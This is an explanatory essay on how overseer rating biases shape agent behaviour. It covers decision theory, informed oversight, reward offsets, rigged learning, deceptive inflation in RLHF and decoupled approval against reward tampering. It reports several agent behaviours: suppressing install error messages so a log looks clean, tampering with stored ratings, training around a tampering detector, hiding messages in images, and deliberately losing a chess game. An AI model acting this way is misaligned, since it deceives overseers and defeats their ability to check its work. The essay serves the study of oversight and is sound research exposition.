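The notation do(a) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and means that someone sets the action to a from outside the diagram. A low barometer reading is normally evidence of a coming storm, but it isn't if someone has pushed the needle down by hand. Likewise, an action set by intervention no longer depends on earlier events, so it is no longer evidence about them.

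The agent must choose between the same two methods when it calculates its expected reward. An evidential agent maximises E[R | a], and a causal agent maximises E[R | do(a)].

Causal decision theorists agree that, once the agent has acted, the evidential formula gives the most accurate estimate of the value it achieved. They object only to using the formula to choose actions. But the agent will choose by whatever formula determines its reward. An overseer who favours causal decision theory must therefore either misstate the value achieved or accept an agent that chooses by what the overseer considers the wrong method. Oesterheld suggests that the overseer might prefer to misstate the value so that the agent chooses by the causal method.

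The table gives his results for two extreme cases. In one, the overseer sees so much of the outcome that knowing the action would add nothing to the estimate of V. In the other, the overseer learns about V only from the action.

| Agent's theory | Overseer's theory | Behaviour if the overseer sees the outcome | Behaviour if the overseer sees only the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Causal | Causal | Causal |
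| Causal | Evidential | Causal | Evidential |
| Evidential | Causal | Evidential | Causal |
| Evidential | Evidential | Evidential | Evidential |

If the overseer sees the outcome, both formulas give the same rating, and the agent uses its own theory to weigh the possible ratings. If the overseer sees only the action, the rating already reflects how the overseer weighs the possible outcomes, so the agent's theory has no further effect.

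The proofs use the law of total expectation, which implies that nobody can expect new evidence to raise or lower their estimate on average. Suppose the agent gives the report a 40% chance of being sound, so it values sending at 4. The overseer will run a test before rating the decision. The agent thinks the test has a one-in-three chance of raising the probability of soundness to 80% and a two-in-three chance of lowering it to 20%. The overseer will then rate sending at either 8 or 2. The agent expects an average rating of 1/3 × 8 + 2/3 × 2 = 4, the value it started with. The expected rating matches the agent's own value because the overseer knows everything the agent knows and reasons from the same probabilities. The overseer who gave the report a 70% chance did not know what the agent had found by reading it.

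Here is the derivation for an evidential agent whose overseer is causal and sees only the action:

1. E[R | a] = E[ E[V | do(a), K] | a ]. This replaces R with the causal overseer's formula and leaves out o, because the overseer observes nothing besides the action.
2. = Σ P(k | a) · E[V | do(a), k]. This writes the outer expectation as a sum over everything the overseer might privately know.
3. = Σ P(k) · E[V | do(a), k]. The agent's action is not evidence about the overseer's private information, so P(k | a) equals P(k).
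4. = Σ P(k | do(a)) · E[V | do(a), k]. Intervening on the action does not change that information either.
5. = E[V | do(a)]. By the law of total expectation, averaging over what the overseer might know gives the estimate that someone without that knowledge would make. The law applies because the probabilities after an intervention still form an ordinary probability distribution.

The agent used the evidential formula throughout, but it ends up ranking actions by their causal expected value.

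### Newcomb's problem

The standard case in which the two theories disagree is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in 1969. A clear box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor that is right 90% of the time has already forecast the agent's choice, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. The agent's choice cannot change what is in the boxes.

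Suppose the overseer never learns how much the agent collected. In Oesterheld's version of this case, someone invests the money out of the overseer's sight, so the agent's choice is the only clue to the amount. A causal overseer starts with a probability q that the opaque box is full. Taking it alone has an expected value of $1,000,000q and taking both has an expected value of $1,000,000q + $1,000, so taking both scores $1,000 higher whatever q is.

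An evidential overseer treats the agent's choice as evidence about the prediction. An agent that takes the opaque box alone has a 90% chance of finding it full, for an expected payoff of 0.9 × 1,000,000 = $900,000. An agent that takes both boxes has a 10% chance of finding it full, for an expected payoff of 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $101,000. The overseer would still favour taking the opaque box alone with any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time.

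| What the overseer goes by | Rating for opaque box alone | Rating for both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome, opaque box full | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Outcome, opaque box empty | 0 | 1,000 |
| Action only, causal overseer with q = 0.5 | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| Action only, evidential overseer | 900,000 | 101,000 |

When the overseer rates only the action, the agent follows the overseer's decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, an evidential agent with a causal overseer takes both boxes, no matter how reliable it thinks the predictor is, and a causal agent with an evidential overseer takes only the opaque box.

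If the overseer counts the money before giving a rating, causal and evidential overseers give identical ratings, so the agent's choice depends on its own decision theory. A causal agent takes both boxes because this earns $1,000 more whether or not the opaque box is full. An evidential agent takes only the opaque box because it expects that choice to earn $900,000.

The agent's decision theory also determines its choice if a causal overseer secretly looks inside the opaque box before rating that choice. The overseer's private information then depends on the prediction, and the agent's action is evidence about the prediction, so step 3 of the derivation fails. An evidential agent expects a rating of 1,000,000 nine times out of ten if it takes only the opaque box, so it does, contrary to the overseer's theory. Oesterheld therefore advises overseers who want their own theory to determine the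 choice to give their ratings before making any new observations of the world. This makes the reward less accurate and may slow the agent's learning. An overseer who wants to base ratings on both the action and the outcome has to make sure that the agent follows the same decision theory as the overseer.

Each kind of overseer sees the other's ratings as biased, because collecting more ratings does not reduce the disagreement. An evidential theorist points out that agents who take both boxes collect $101,000 on average and agents who take one box collect $900,000, while the causal overseer in the table rates these choices at $501,000 and $500,000. A causal theorist replies that the evidential ratings reward an agent for a sign of good fortune it did not cause. The million is already in the box or it isn't, and either way an agent that leaves the clear box behind gives up $1,000. By either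 standard, the other side's ratings contain an offset difference of $800,000, whatever the value of q.

Better information would not settle the dispute between causal and evidential theorists. Both accept that an agent who takes both boxes will probably leave with only $1,000, and that, for any given contents, the two boxes together hold more than the opaque one. They agree about the true value V(a,s) in each state but disagree about how to average it over the states, so they also disagree about which ratings are biased on average. An evidential theorist calculates that taking both boxes costs $799,000, while a causal theorist calculates that leaving the clear box costs $1,000. Neither figure can be used to support the theory behind it, because calculating the figure requires assuming that theory.

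Oesterheld thinks the choice of theory probably makes no difference in most situations. It could matter more for software, because successful programs often run in many copies, and one copy's decision is strong evidence about what another will do. His results cover a single choice by an agent that already has a model of the world. He leaves open which theory, if either, describes existing learning algorithms.

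### When the agent knows more about its action

Oesterheld's proofs assume that the overseer knows everything the agent knows. Christiano posed the problem of how to rate an agent that may know things the overseer doesn't, and called it "informed oversight". According to Arbital's *Informed oversight*, the ratings are still safe to maximise if the overseer's score is an efficient estimate of the true value relative to the agent. This means that the agent cannot predict the estimate's error, just as a trader in an efficient market cannot predict which prices are too high.

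To see what this requires, write E_agent for an expectation that uses everything the agent knows, including how it arrived at the action. For any action a,

E_agent[R(a)] = E_agent[V(a)] + E_agent[R(a) − V(a)]

The agent maximises the left-hand side, but the overseer wants it to maximise the first term on the right. The last term is the error the agent expects in the rating, and it shifts the expected rating of each action. Apart from a harmless change of scale, the ratings are therefore safe in every decision only if the agent expects the same error for every action. Strict efficiency makes that error zero, but any other constant error would also be safe.

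Whether the agent can predict the overseer's errors matters more than how often they occur. Suppose an overseer overrates a fifth of all actions by 5 points and the agent cannot tell which. The expected error is 1 point for every action, so the agent still chooses well. Now suppose another overseer overrates only one action in a hundred by 5 points, but the agent knows which one. The agent will take that action whenever it is less than 5 points worse than the best alternative.

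An overseer that knows everything the agent knows, and reasons correctly from it, satisfies the condition by the law of total expectation. Greater intelligence is not enough, as Christiano's example of the copied picture showed. Arbital adds the example of a sudoku puzzle with many solutions. The agent solves it and submits some of the squares, which are good if they fit at least one complete solution. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but most of its solutions will not match the agent's squares, so it cannot tell whether they are good. In another example, the overseer wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. If it cannot detect the messages, it has to give every picture the same score, and the agent gains nothing by leaving them out.

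The agent with the sudoku can show its full solution, and the overseer can reward it for doing so, but the agent with the cat picture has no short proof that the picture contains no message. It could prove only that a picture does contain one, and an agent that wants a high rating has no reason to do that. A comment on the Arbital page observes that realistic cases involve many arguments on both sides, so the overseer needs a way to elicit the arguments against an action. Rewarding the agent for these arguments creates a new problem if the agent also chooses the action, because it will favour actions that give it a lot to reveal.

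Arbital also considers letting the overseer see the agent's reasoning as well as its action. This would give the missing information to the overseer only if the overseer understood how the agent's mind works.

*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes a remedy that needs only a very weak detector. As long as the overseer has some chance of catching a forbidden action, it can set a penalty inversely proportional to that chance. For example, if a forbidden action earns 1 point when it escapes detection and the overseer catches one in 1,000, a penalty of 1,000 points gives the action an expected reward of 0.999 − 1 = −0.001. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham likewise argued that criminal punishment should be more severe when it is less certain.

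The penalty deters only actions that the agent knows are forbidden, and the detector must almost never flag a harmless one. If it wrongly flagged a harmless action once in 2,000 times, that action would lose half a point on average. The overseer also needs a rating scale that goes down to −1,000.

### Marking down what the overseer does not understand

A simpler policy is to give a low rating to any action whose rationale the overseer does not understand. This limits the agent to what the overseer can follow, as with Christiano's Arthur, but the limit might be acceptable if the overseer later becomes more capable. However, the policy rules out actions that work well for reasons that are very hard to discover. A more capable overseer might eventually understand these actions, but by then the agent may also be more capable, and its best actions may work for reasons that are even harder to understand.

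The policy is also hard to apply, because understanding is a matter of degree. The overseer understands some consequences of almost any action but not others, and it cannot rule out consequences it has never thought of. Someone guarding a computer network could watch every bit that crosses it and still miss a harmless-looking sequence that does damage. Because the policy marks down only actions that look unfamiliar, it pushes the agent towards actions that look familiar, including any with a hidden fault.

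The overseer could ask the agent to explain each action, which helps when the action is good for a reason the agent can state. But the overseer sometimes needs to hear why an action is bad, and the agent may also rely on patterns in its training data that are too complicated to explain briefly. The overseer could instead approve kinds of action that have worked before, without asking why, but the agent may know that those earlier actions only appeared to work.

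An overseer could also ask, "How much would I approve of this action if I had thought of it myself?" The overseer would sometimes approve a bad action, but it would also make mistakes if it acted alone. A person who chooses an action because they understand why it works will choose one with a hidden fault only by bad luck. But an agent that searches many possible actions for the highest rating is much more likely to find such an action, because some hidden faults raise the rating.

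This difference shrinks if the overseer also learns by trial and error. Suppose a person tries many ways of protecting a network, checks each with an imperfect attack detector and keeps the one that produces the fewest alarms. That person may end up with a measure that disables the detector, even though no agent was involved. An overseer who reasons from past success in this way risks the same mistake in its ratings, even if it rates every action before seeing the result. But it would lose much useful knowledge by refusing to reason this way, since people often know that something works without knowing why.

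An overseer that marks down unfamiliar actions loses more when the best of them is much better than the best action it understands. If the best action it understands is worth 6 and the best one it doesn't understand is worth 7, it loses only 1 point. The loss is far larger in tasks such as finding a new cure, where people want the agent because they do not know what to do.

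## When actions affect the rating process

Adding the same amount to every rating leaves the agent's choice unchanged only if every action leads to the same number of ratings. The agent with the report met this condition because it chose once and received one rating. An agent that works in steps may get a rating after each step, so its actions can affect how many ratings it collects, which rule the overseer applies and what the overseer sees. Biases that cancel out in a single choice can then badly distort the agent's choices.

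### A rating at every step

Agents that work in steps usually maximise a discounted sum of rewards. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value.

Suppose that finishing a task is worth 10, every other step is worth 0, and the agent could finish on its next step. An overseer who rates every step 0.2 too high gives 10.2 for finishing, and the ratings then stop. If the agent walks in a circle for ever instead, it collects

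0.2 + 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.99² × 0.2 + … = 0.2 / (1 − 0.99) = 20

so it never finishes. In general, if finishing is worth G and the overseer adds c to every step, looping beats finishing when

c · γ / (1 − γ) > G

With G = 10 and γ = 0.99, the agent loops if c is above about 0.1, or 1% of the value of the task. The more weight the agent gives to the future, the smaller the bias needed. The threshold for c is 1.1 when γ = 0.9 and 0.01 when γ = 0.999. An agent that does not discount at all will loop for any positive c.

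An overseer who is too strict causes the opposite fault. Suppose every rating is 0.2 too low and the agent is 100 steps from the goal. After discounting, the penalties along the way total −12.7 and the 10 points at the goal are worth 3.7, so the journey is worth −9. If the agent can end the task at once, for example by walking off the edge of the map, it loses only 0.2. It therefore quits, although without the bias the journey would have been worth 3.7 and quitting would have been worth 0. With these numbers, the agent gives up whenever the goal is more than 41 steps away.

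The same constant is harmless if the task never ends. Every policy then receives a rating at every step, so an extra 0.2 per step adds 20 to the value of each policy and cancels in the comparison. It also cancels if every attempt lasts a fixed number of steps. The constant can distort the agent's choices when the length of the task depends on what the agent does. One remedy is to keep giving the agent the constant after the task ends. If an agent that has finished still receives 0.2 per step, finishing is worth 10 + 20 = 30 and looping is worth 20, so the difference is 10 again.

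The zero point of a rating scale, which was arbitrary in a single choice, therefore matters once an agent can decide when to stop. A reward model fitted to comparisons may not determine that zero point. If raters only compare clips of equal length, adding a constant to every step's reward changes both clips' totals equally, so the raters' choices contain no information about the constant. This does not affect a chatbot that gets one score per answer, but it could affect an agent scored on each step of a long task.

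### Positive circuits

People who train agents by hand tend to give more reward than punishment. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone reviewed the records of 46 people who had trained agents, 27 of them to play Tetris and 19 to drive a simulated car out of a valley. Over the session, 45 of the 46 gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more positive reward even though their agents could not clear ten lines in a game. In an earlier experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 trainers gave positive reward more often than negative during the first quarter of the session, when agents generally perform worst.

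This is not a constant offset, since the trainers also punished their agents, but it has the same effect wherever the agent can find a loop whose rewards add up to more than zero, which Knox and Stone call a positive circuit. Researchers already knew of the problem from other kinds of reward, but Knox and Stone connected it to human trainers. They also noticed that earlier systems for learning from human reward had all used unusually heavy discounting, mostly with discount factors between 0.7 and 0.9, and that nobody had pointed this out.

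To test the explanation, Knox and Stone took 19 reward models fitted to the car trainers' feedback and used each one to train agents with discount factors from 0 to 1. An attempt ended after 400 steps if the car had not got out. By the end of training, agents with a discount factor of 1 performed as badly as possible under all 19 models, and those with 0.99 did so under 18. Yet for every model, the agent collected more predicted human reward per attempt at a discount factor of 1 than at 0. Knox and Stone watched agents trained on five of the models, and all five were going in loops.

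Those 19 models came from people who had trained agents that considered only the immediate reward. These trainers might have behaved differently with a more far-sighted agent, so Knox and Stone recruited people online to teach a simulated robot to cross a grid of 30 squares, and gave each of them an agent with one of five discount factors. Of the 42 trainers whose results they kept, fewer succeeded as the discount factor rose. Success differed clearly between discount factors of 0 and 1 (p = 0.0006) and between 0 and 0.9 (p = 0.03), although each group had only seven to ten people. Some trainers adapted. Those who succeeded with far-sighted agents had given relatively more punishment, and one person in the 0.9 group reported that the robot responded only to the punishment key. But adapting was often not enough, as 35 of the 42 reward models contained a positive circuit, including half of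 those from people who had mostly punished.

An agent with a discount factor of 0 has no reason to loop, because it ignores everything after the current step. But the trainer has to teach it each move, because a reward for reaching the goal doesn't influence the earlier steps. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, tried the other remedy and made the task endless. When the robot reached the goal, it went back to the start and kept accumulating rewards. Performance was now generally high for discount factors below 1 and did not depend on which one was used, as the arithmetic of endless tasks would suggest. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 could also learn where the goal was instead of memorising a route, which helped it when the environment changed.

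The robot's program could recalculate the value of every square about 40 times per move, which is impossible in a large task. When Knox and Stone switched to a program that mostly updated the squares near the robot, as many practical algorithms do, performance fell even in the endless version. They attribute this to the same surplus of positive reward. The surplus may hurt performance because visited squares gain positive values while the rest keep their starting value of zero, so the robot stays where it has already been.

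### Survival bonuses in imitation learning

A per-step offset can also come from the training method, even when no person rates leniently. In adversarial imitation learning, the agent learns to copy an expert's recorded behaviour. A second program, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that each step came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent's reward rises with D. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues showed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) that the formula for turning D into a reward can matter as much as what the discriminator has learned.

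One common formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so it acts as a survival bonus that rewards every step before the task ends. Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the effect with three locations: a start, a middle and a goal. The expert goes from the start to the middle and then to the goal. Another agent might go to the middle, back to the start and to the middle again before reaching the goal.

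The move from start to middle makes up half of the expert's steps and half of this agent's, so D is 1/2 for that move and the reward is about 0.30 (in base-10 logarithms). The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the agent's, so D is 2/3 and the reward is about 0.48. The expert never goes back, so the backward move earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two paths are worth

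expert's path: 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.48 ≈ 0.77

path with a loop: 0.30 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.30 + 0.99³ × 0.48 ≈ 1.06

The agent gets more reward for the detour than for copying the expert exactly. The direct path would give more reward only if the reward for the first move were below about 0.01.

Another common formula, log(D), is never positive, so each step lowers the agent's total reward and the agent does better by ending the task early. A third formula can take either sign, but it starts out mostly negative because the discriminator easily recognises an untrained agent's clumsy steps. Agents trained with it also learn to finish early to avoid further penalties.

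These offsets can also make a method look better than it is. If the task is to keep an episode going as long as possible, an agent with an always-positive reward may do well even if it has learned nothing from the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues note that the right built-in offset can give good results even without expert recordings.

Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy resembles applying the constant after the task has ended. Most programs implicitly set all rewards after the task ends to zero. Kostrikov and colleagues instead add an artificial final state in which the agent stays for ever, and the discriminator scores that state like any other. If the expert reaches it quickly, the agent is also rewarded for having finished, so it no longer gains by delaying.

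Later work found drawbacks to adding an artificial state. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that the learned final reward does not handle tasks with several endings, only some of which count as success. Its version of the method also needed more training data than the original approach without the artificial state. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) adds that the remedy turns a finite task into an infinite one and requires developers to add the extra state to every environment.

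### Rigged learning

Some agents have to find out which rating rule is correct while they are already acting. Suppose such an agent can take action x or action y, and there are two candidate rules.

| | Action x | Action y |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Rule 1 | 0 | 1 |

Action y scores one point more than x under either rule. But suppose that choosing x makes rule 0 correct and choosing y makes rule 1 correct, perhaps because the overseer's answer depends on what the agent does first. The agent then receives 5 for x and 1 for y, so it picks x. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong used an argument of this form in *Why we want unbiased learning processes*. He called such a learning process "biased" in that essay and later "rigged", which avoids confusion with biased ratings.

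Rule 0 gives every action 5 points more than rule 1 does, so the two rules differ only by a constant. If the agent could not change which rule was correct, this constant would be harmless however large it was, like the overseer's extra points for a sound report. But if the action affects which rule applies, the expected constant is Σ P(s | a) · c(s), which differs between actions. The agent in the table therefore gives up one point of real value to get the 5 extra points from rule 0.

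Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, set out two conditions that a learning process should meet. Let h be the agent's complete history of actions and observations, and let R be a candidate rule that scores such histories. A learning process is a way of assigning a probability P(R | h) to each rule. It is uninfluenceable if

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

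where μ runs over the possible environments. The correct rule then depends on the environment alone, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about which environment it is in.

The second condition, unriggability, is weaker. Each history has an expected rule, which is the average of the candidate rules weighted by their probabilities given that history. The process is unriggable if the average of these expected rules over all histories is the same whatever policy the agent follows, both from the start and from any later point. The agent can still learn which rule is correct, but it cannot push the result in a chosen direction on average.

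In the running example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue and accepts the first answer as final. Being a banker is worth 10 to a child who should be a banker, and being a doctor is worth 1 to a child who should be a doctor. If the parents are certain to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask.

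In an intermediate case, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. Whichever parent the child asks, the answer is "banker" half the time, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the correct career depends on which parent the child asks.

Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy sacrifices reward with certainty if another policy is guaranteed to do better under every candidate rule, as when the agent in the table picks x. They prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never does this if it maximises its expected reward. They also prove that a process is riggable if and only if its candidate rules could be replaced, without changing the structure of the learning, by others that would lead the agent to sacrifice reward with certainty. A riggable process may therefore cause no such sacrifice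 with its present rules, but it would with some other set.

An unriggable process can also create very bad incentives. In another example, a coin decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets 1 point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can press a switch so that it gets the point if its opponent wins instead. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one whose win earns the point, so the process is unriggable. The agent presses the switch because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

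They also prove that, if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has the same expected rule after every history as some uninfluenceable process. The two processes lead to the same behaviour, so the chess player still doesn't try to win under the equivalent process. That process may also use rules that nobody intended. For the child with two independent parents, one equivalent process rewards one and a half times the banker's score minus half the doctor's when both parents say "banker".

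### Pointless questions and avoided ones

Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example on a small grid. Money lies one square north of the agent and a stethoscope one square south. The parents stand to the west and east, with the mother further away. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that has asked nobody treats the two careers as equally likely to be correct. They counted the mother's answer as the true one and compared a standard agent with a "counterfactual" agent, for which the correct rule is whatever the mother would say if asked.

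| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Reward by its own account | True reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each either answer, independently | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
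| Both the same, either answer | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent already knows the mother's answer but has to walk over and hear it before the money counts in full. In the second, it also knows the answer it would get, and avoids asking because hearing "doctor" would reduce its reward. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer, and when the parents disagree, it pursues the wrong career.

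The counterfactual agent avoids these faults because nothing it does can change what the mother would have said. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent told to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope in an hour's time can write the note itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it is told instead to maximise the reward that someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. The method works for any learning process, but developers have to define the counterfactual in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". This conflicts with the wish to keep correcting an agent while it runs. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process that people can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable.

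A commenter on Armstrong's essay suggested a simpler solution, in which the agent chooses each action using its current estimate of the correct rule and updates the estimate only afterwards. This works for the table of two rules. If the agent currently gives rule 0 a probability of q, it expects 5q from x and 5q + 1 from y, so it picks y whatever q is. Armstrong replied that the estimate depends on the agent's actions. That is true, but the agent still has no incentive to change the overseer's answers, although it may change them by accident and later act on the changed answers.

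The larger drawback of this solution is that such an agent assigns no value to learning which rule is correct. In the last row of the table, it would take the money straight away for an average of 4.9, although asking first is worth 5.2. The loss is small only because the money is worth much more than the stethoscope. If both were worth 10, asking first would be worth 9.7 and not asking would still be worth 4.9.

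### What the overseer sees

An agent can also change the evidence the overseer sees without changing the rule the overseer applies to it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this for RLHF in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, the agent sees everything that happens, but the overseer sees only part of it. The overseer forms a belief about the rest and rates everything that happened by its expected value under that belief. Standard training treats these ratings as accurate, so it favours policies whose results look good to the overseer.

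Let V be the true value of a course of events and R the overseer's rating. The overestimation is R − V when the rating is too high and 0 otherwise, and the underestimation is V − R when the rating is too low and 0 otherwise. Lang and colleagues use these quantities to define two faults, each relative to a reference policy such as the best one available:

- A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation than the reference policy and also a higher average rating.
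- A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation than the reference policy and also a lower average true value.

Neither definition refers to the agent's intentions. Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these faults must occur whenever training on the ratings leads to the wrong policy, provided that what happens fully determines what the overseer sees. The argument is short:

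1. By definition, R = V + overestimation − underestimation, and the same holds for the averages.
2. Suppose one policy has the highest average rating but not the highest true value, and another has the highest true value but not the highest rating.
3. The first policy then has a higher average R than the second and a lower average V, so its overestimation minus its underestimation must be larger.
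4. Either its overestimation is higher, which together with the higher rating is deceptive inflation, or its underestimation is lower, which together with the lower true value is overjustification.

In the main example, an agent installs two pieces of software, a graphics driver and a toolkit called CUDA, and the overseer reads the log. The agent can suppress any error messages from the CUDA installation by adding a few characters to the command. If that installation then fails, the log shows only the driver, as it would if the agent had never tried to install CUDA.

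Suppose the driver is worth 1 point, a failed installation subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts 1 more. An open failure has a true value of −4, and the overseer, who can read the error message, rates it at −4. A hidden failure has a true value of −5, while never trying has a value of 1. An overseer who thinks the two are equally likely rates the log at 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2. Hiding the error therefore raises the rating by 2 points, even though it lowers the true value by 1. Hiding raises the rating as long as the overseer puts the chance of a hidden failure below five in six.

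Overjustification arises when the overseer is suspicious of the agent. If a successful installation prints no output, an overseer who tends to assume that the agent skipped it will underrate the success. The agent then gains by printing a long log, even though the overseer would prefer not to read it.

Lang and colleagues confirmed the hidden-error example with a simulated overseer, and the agent switched between hiding errors and showing them exactly where the theory predicted. This checks the calculation but does not estimate how often trained systems behave this way, because real overseers do not assign precise probabilities to everything they cannot see. They also show that the problem disappears if the overseer knows the agent's exact policy and reasons perfectly from it, since the average rating then equals the average true value even if the overseer sees nothing. For example, an overseer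 who knew that the agent always suppressed errors would not take a short log as evidence that there were none.

Developers could try to model the overseer's beliefs and correct the ratings for the effect of those beliefs. They could also separate the action the agent takes from the action the overseer rates.

### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) took the second approach in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. They were concerned with tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that delivers its feedback. In their method, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy at each step. It carries out one and asks the overseer to rate the other, called the query. Training then adjusts the policy according to the query's rating.

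To see why this helps, imagine an agent that can either work, which the overseer rates at 1, or press a button, which the overseer rates at 0 but which adds 100 to the next rating. In ordinary training, working earns 1 and pressing the button earns 100, so the agent learns to press it. Now suppose the agent presses the button half the time but asks for a rating of a separately drawn action. The average rating is then 1 + 50 = 51 for working and 0 + 50 = 50 for pressing the button. The average bonus is the same for both, so the agent learns to work.

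The proof assumes that tampering adds an amount that depends on the state of the world but not on the query. Write δ(k) for the overseer's honest rating of query k and c for the added amount. A standard training step changes the policy in proportion to the rating times ∇ log π(k), the direction that makes k more probable. Because k is independent of the action taken, and so of c, the average change is

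E[(δ(k) + c) · ∇ log π(k)] = E[δ(k) · ∇ log π(k)] + E[c] · E[∇ log π(k)]

The last factor is always zero because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1. The tampering therefore has no effect on the average step, however large c is.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where the distance between two blocks stored the rating, and the agent could push the blocks. Its task was to collect small apples worth 1 each and then unlock a door to reach a large apple worth 10, which ended the attempt. They counted an attempt as tampering if the stored rating ever differed from the true one by more than 10.

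| Training method | Attempts with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with feedback the agent cannot reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row could gain nothing by tampering, so its 6% presumably reflects accidental bumps. Decoupled approval had the same rate, but most of the improvement came from using a discount factor of 0. Both approval methods in the table do this, as Knox and Stone recommended for human trainers, and rely on the overseer's rating to take later consequences into account. An agent trained this way tampers when a block is within reach but does not go looking for one. This change alone reduced tampering from 78% to 18%, and decoupling reduced it further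 to 6%. With a second learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

The detector caught almost every case of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it, but an agent that had trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of attempts. Decoupled approval does not need the overseer to recognise tampering.

The method needs accurate approval, which in this experiment came from a program trained on the true rewards. A human overseer would have to judge actions the agent never takes by imagining their results. The ratings would then depend on the overseer's forecasts, so they would lose information in the same way as ratings given before the result is known.

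The assumption that tampering affects all queries equally is also strong, and Uesato and colleagues expect it to fail in many real settings. They describe "self-aggrandizing" actions, which raise the rating only of queries about themselves. An example is a message that persuades the overseer that sending such messages is a good idea. Decoupling also does not remove a bias that the overseer already has. An overseer who likes short, clean logs and does not know what the extra characters in the command do may approve of that command whenever the agent asks about it. The offset then depends on the query itself, and the agent learns to hide its errors without tampering with anything.

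## How training passes rater bias into a model's behaviour

An overseer's bias can affect an agent's behaviour even if the agent never interferes with its ratings. In chatbot training, the bias passes first into the reward model's scores and then into how often the chatbot gives each kind of answer. If both steps work perfectly, simple formulas give the size of the bias after each one. Real training only approximates these ideal steps, so experiments are needed to measure how much of the bias gets through.

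### From choices to scores

The Bradley-Terry model can also be written in terms of odds. If raters choose answer y over answer y′ with probability P, the natural logarithm of the odds P/(1 − P) equals the difference between the two scores:

ln [P / (1 − P)] = r(y) − r(y′)

If raters choose a flattering answer over an equally good blunt one 60% of the time, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. A reward model that fits these choices exactly therefore scores the flattering answer ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 higher. This bias does not cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, whereas an offset shared by every answer to the prompt would.

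An offset of 0.41 is most likely to reverse a ranking on questions that raters find hard to judge. If raters would choose the better of two plain answers 90% of the time, the true gap is ln 9 ≈ 2.2. Adding flattery to the worse answer reduces the gap to about 1.8, and raters still choose the better answer 86% of the time. But if the difference in quality is subtle and they would choose the better plain answer only 55% of the time, the true gap is 0.2, and the same flattery puts the worse answer ahead.

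### From scores to behaviour

A chatbot's policy gives each possible answer to a prompt some probability. Developers usually don't let training raise the reward without restraint. They subtract a penalty for departing from the starting model, which keeps the chatbot from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and π(y) for the probability after training. Training then maximises

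Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · ln [π(y) / π₀(y)]

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. (Shapira and colleagues, whose analysis of sycophancy uses the same objective, write β for the inverse of this number.)

The best policy has an exact formula, which takes four steps to derive:

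1. Define a candidate policy π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β · ln [π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β · ln Z.
3. Putting this in place of r(y) turns the objective into β · ln Z − β · Σ π(y) · ln [π(y)/π*(y)].
4. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between π and π*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same. Since Z does not depend on π, the objective is highest when π = π*.

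Training therefore multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales. If the bias adds b to the score of every flattering answer, the multiplier for those answers grows by a factor of exp(b/β), while the multiplier for the others stays as it was. Compared with training on unbiased scores, the bias multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by

exp(b/β)

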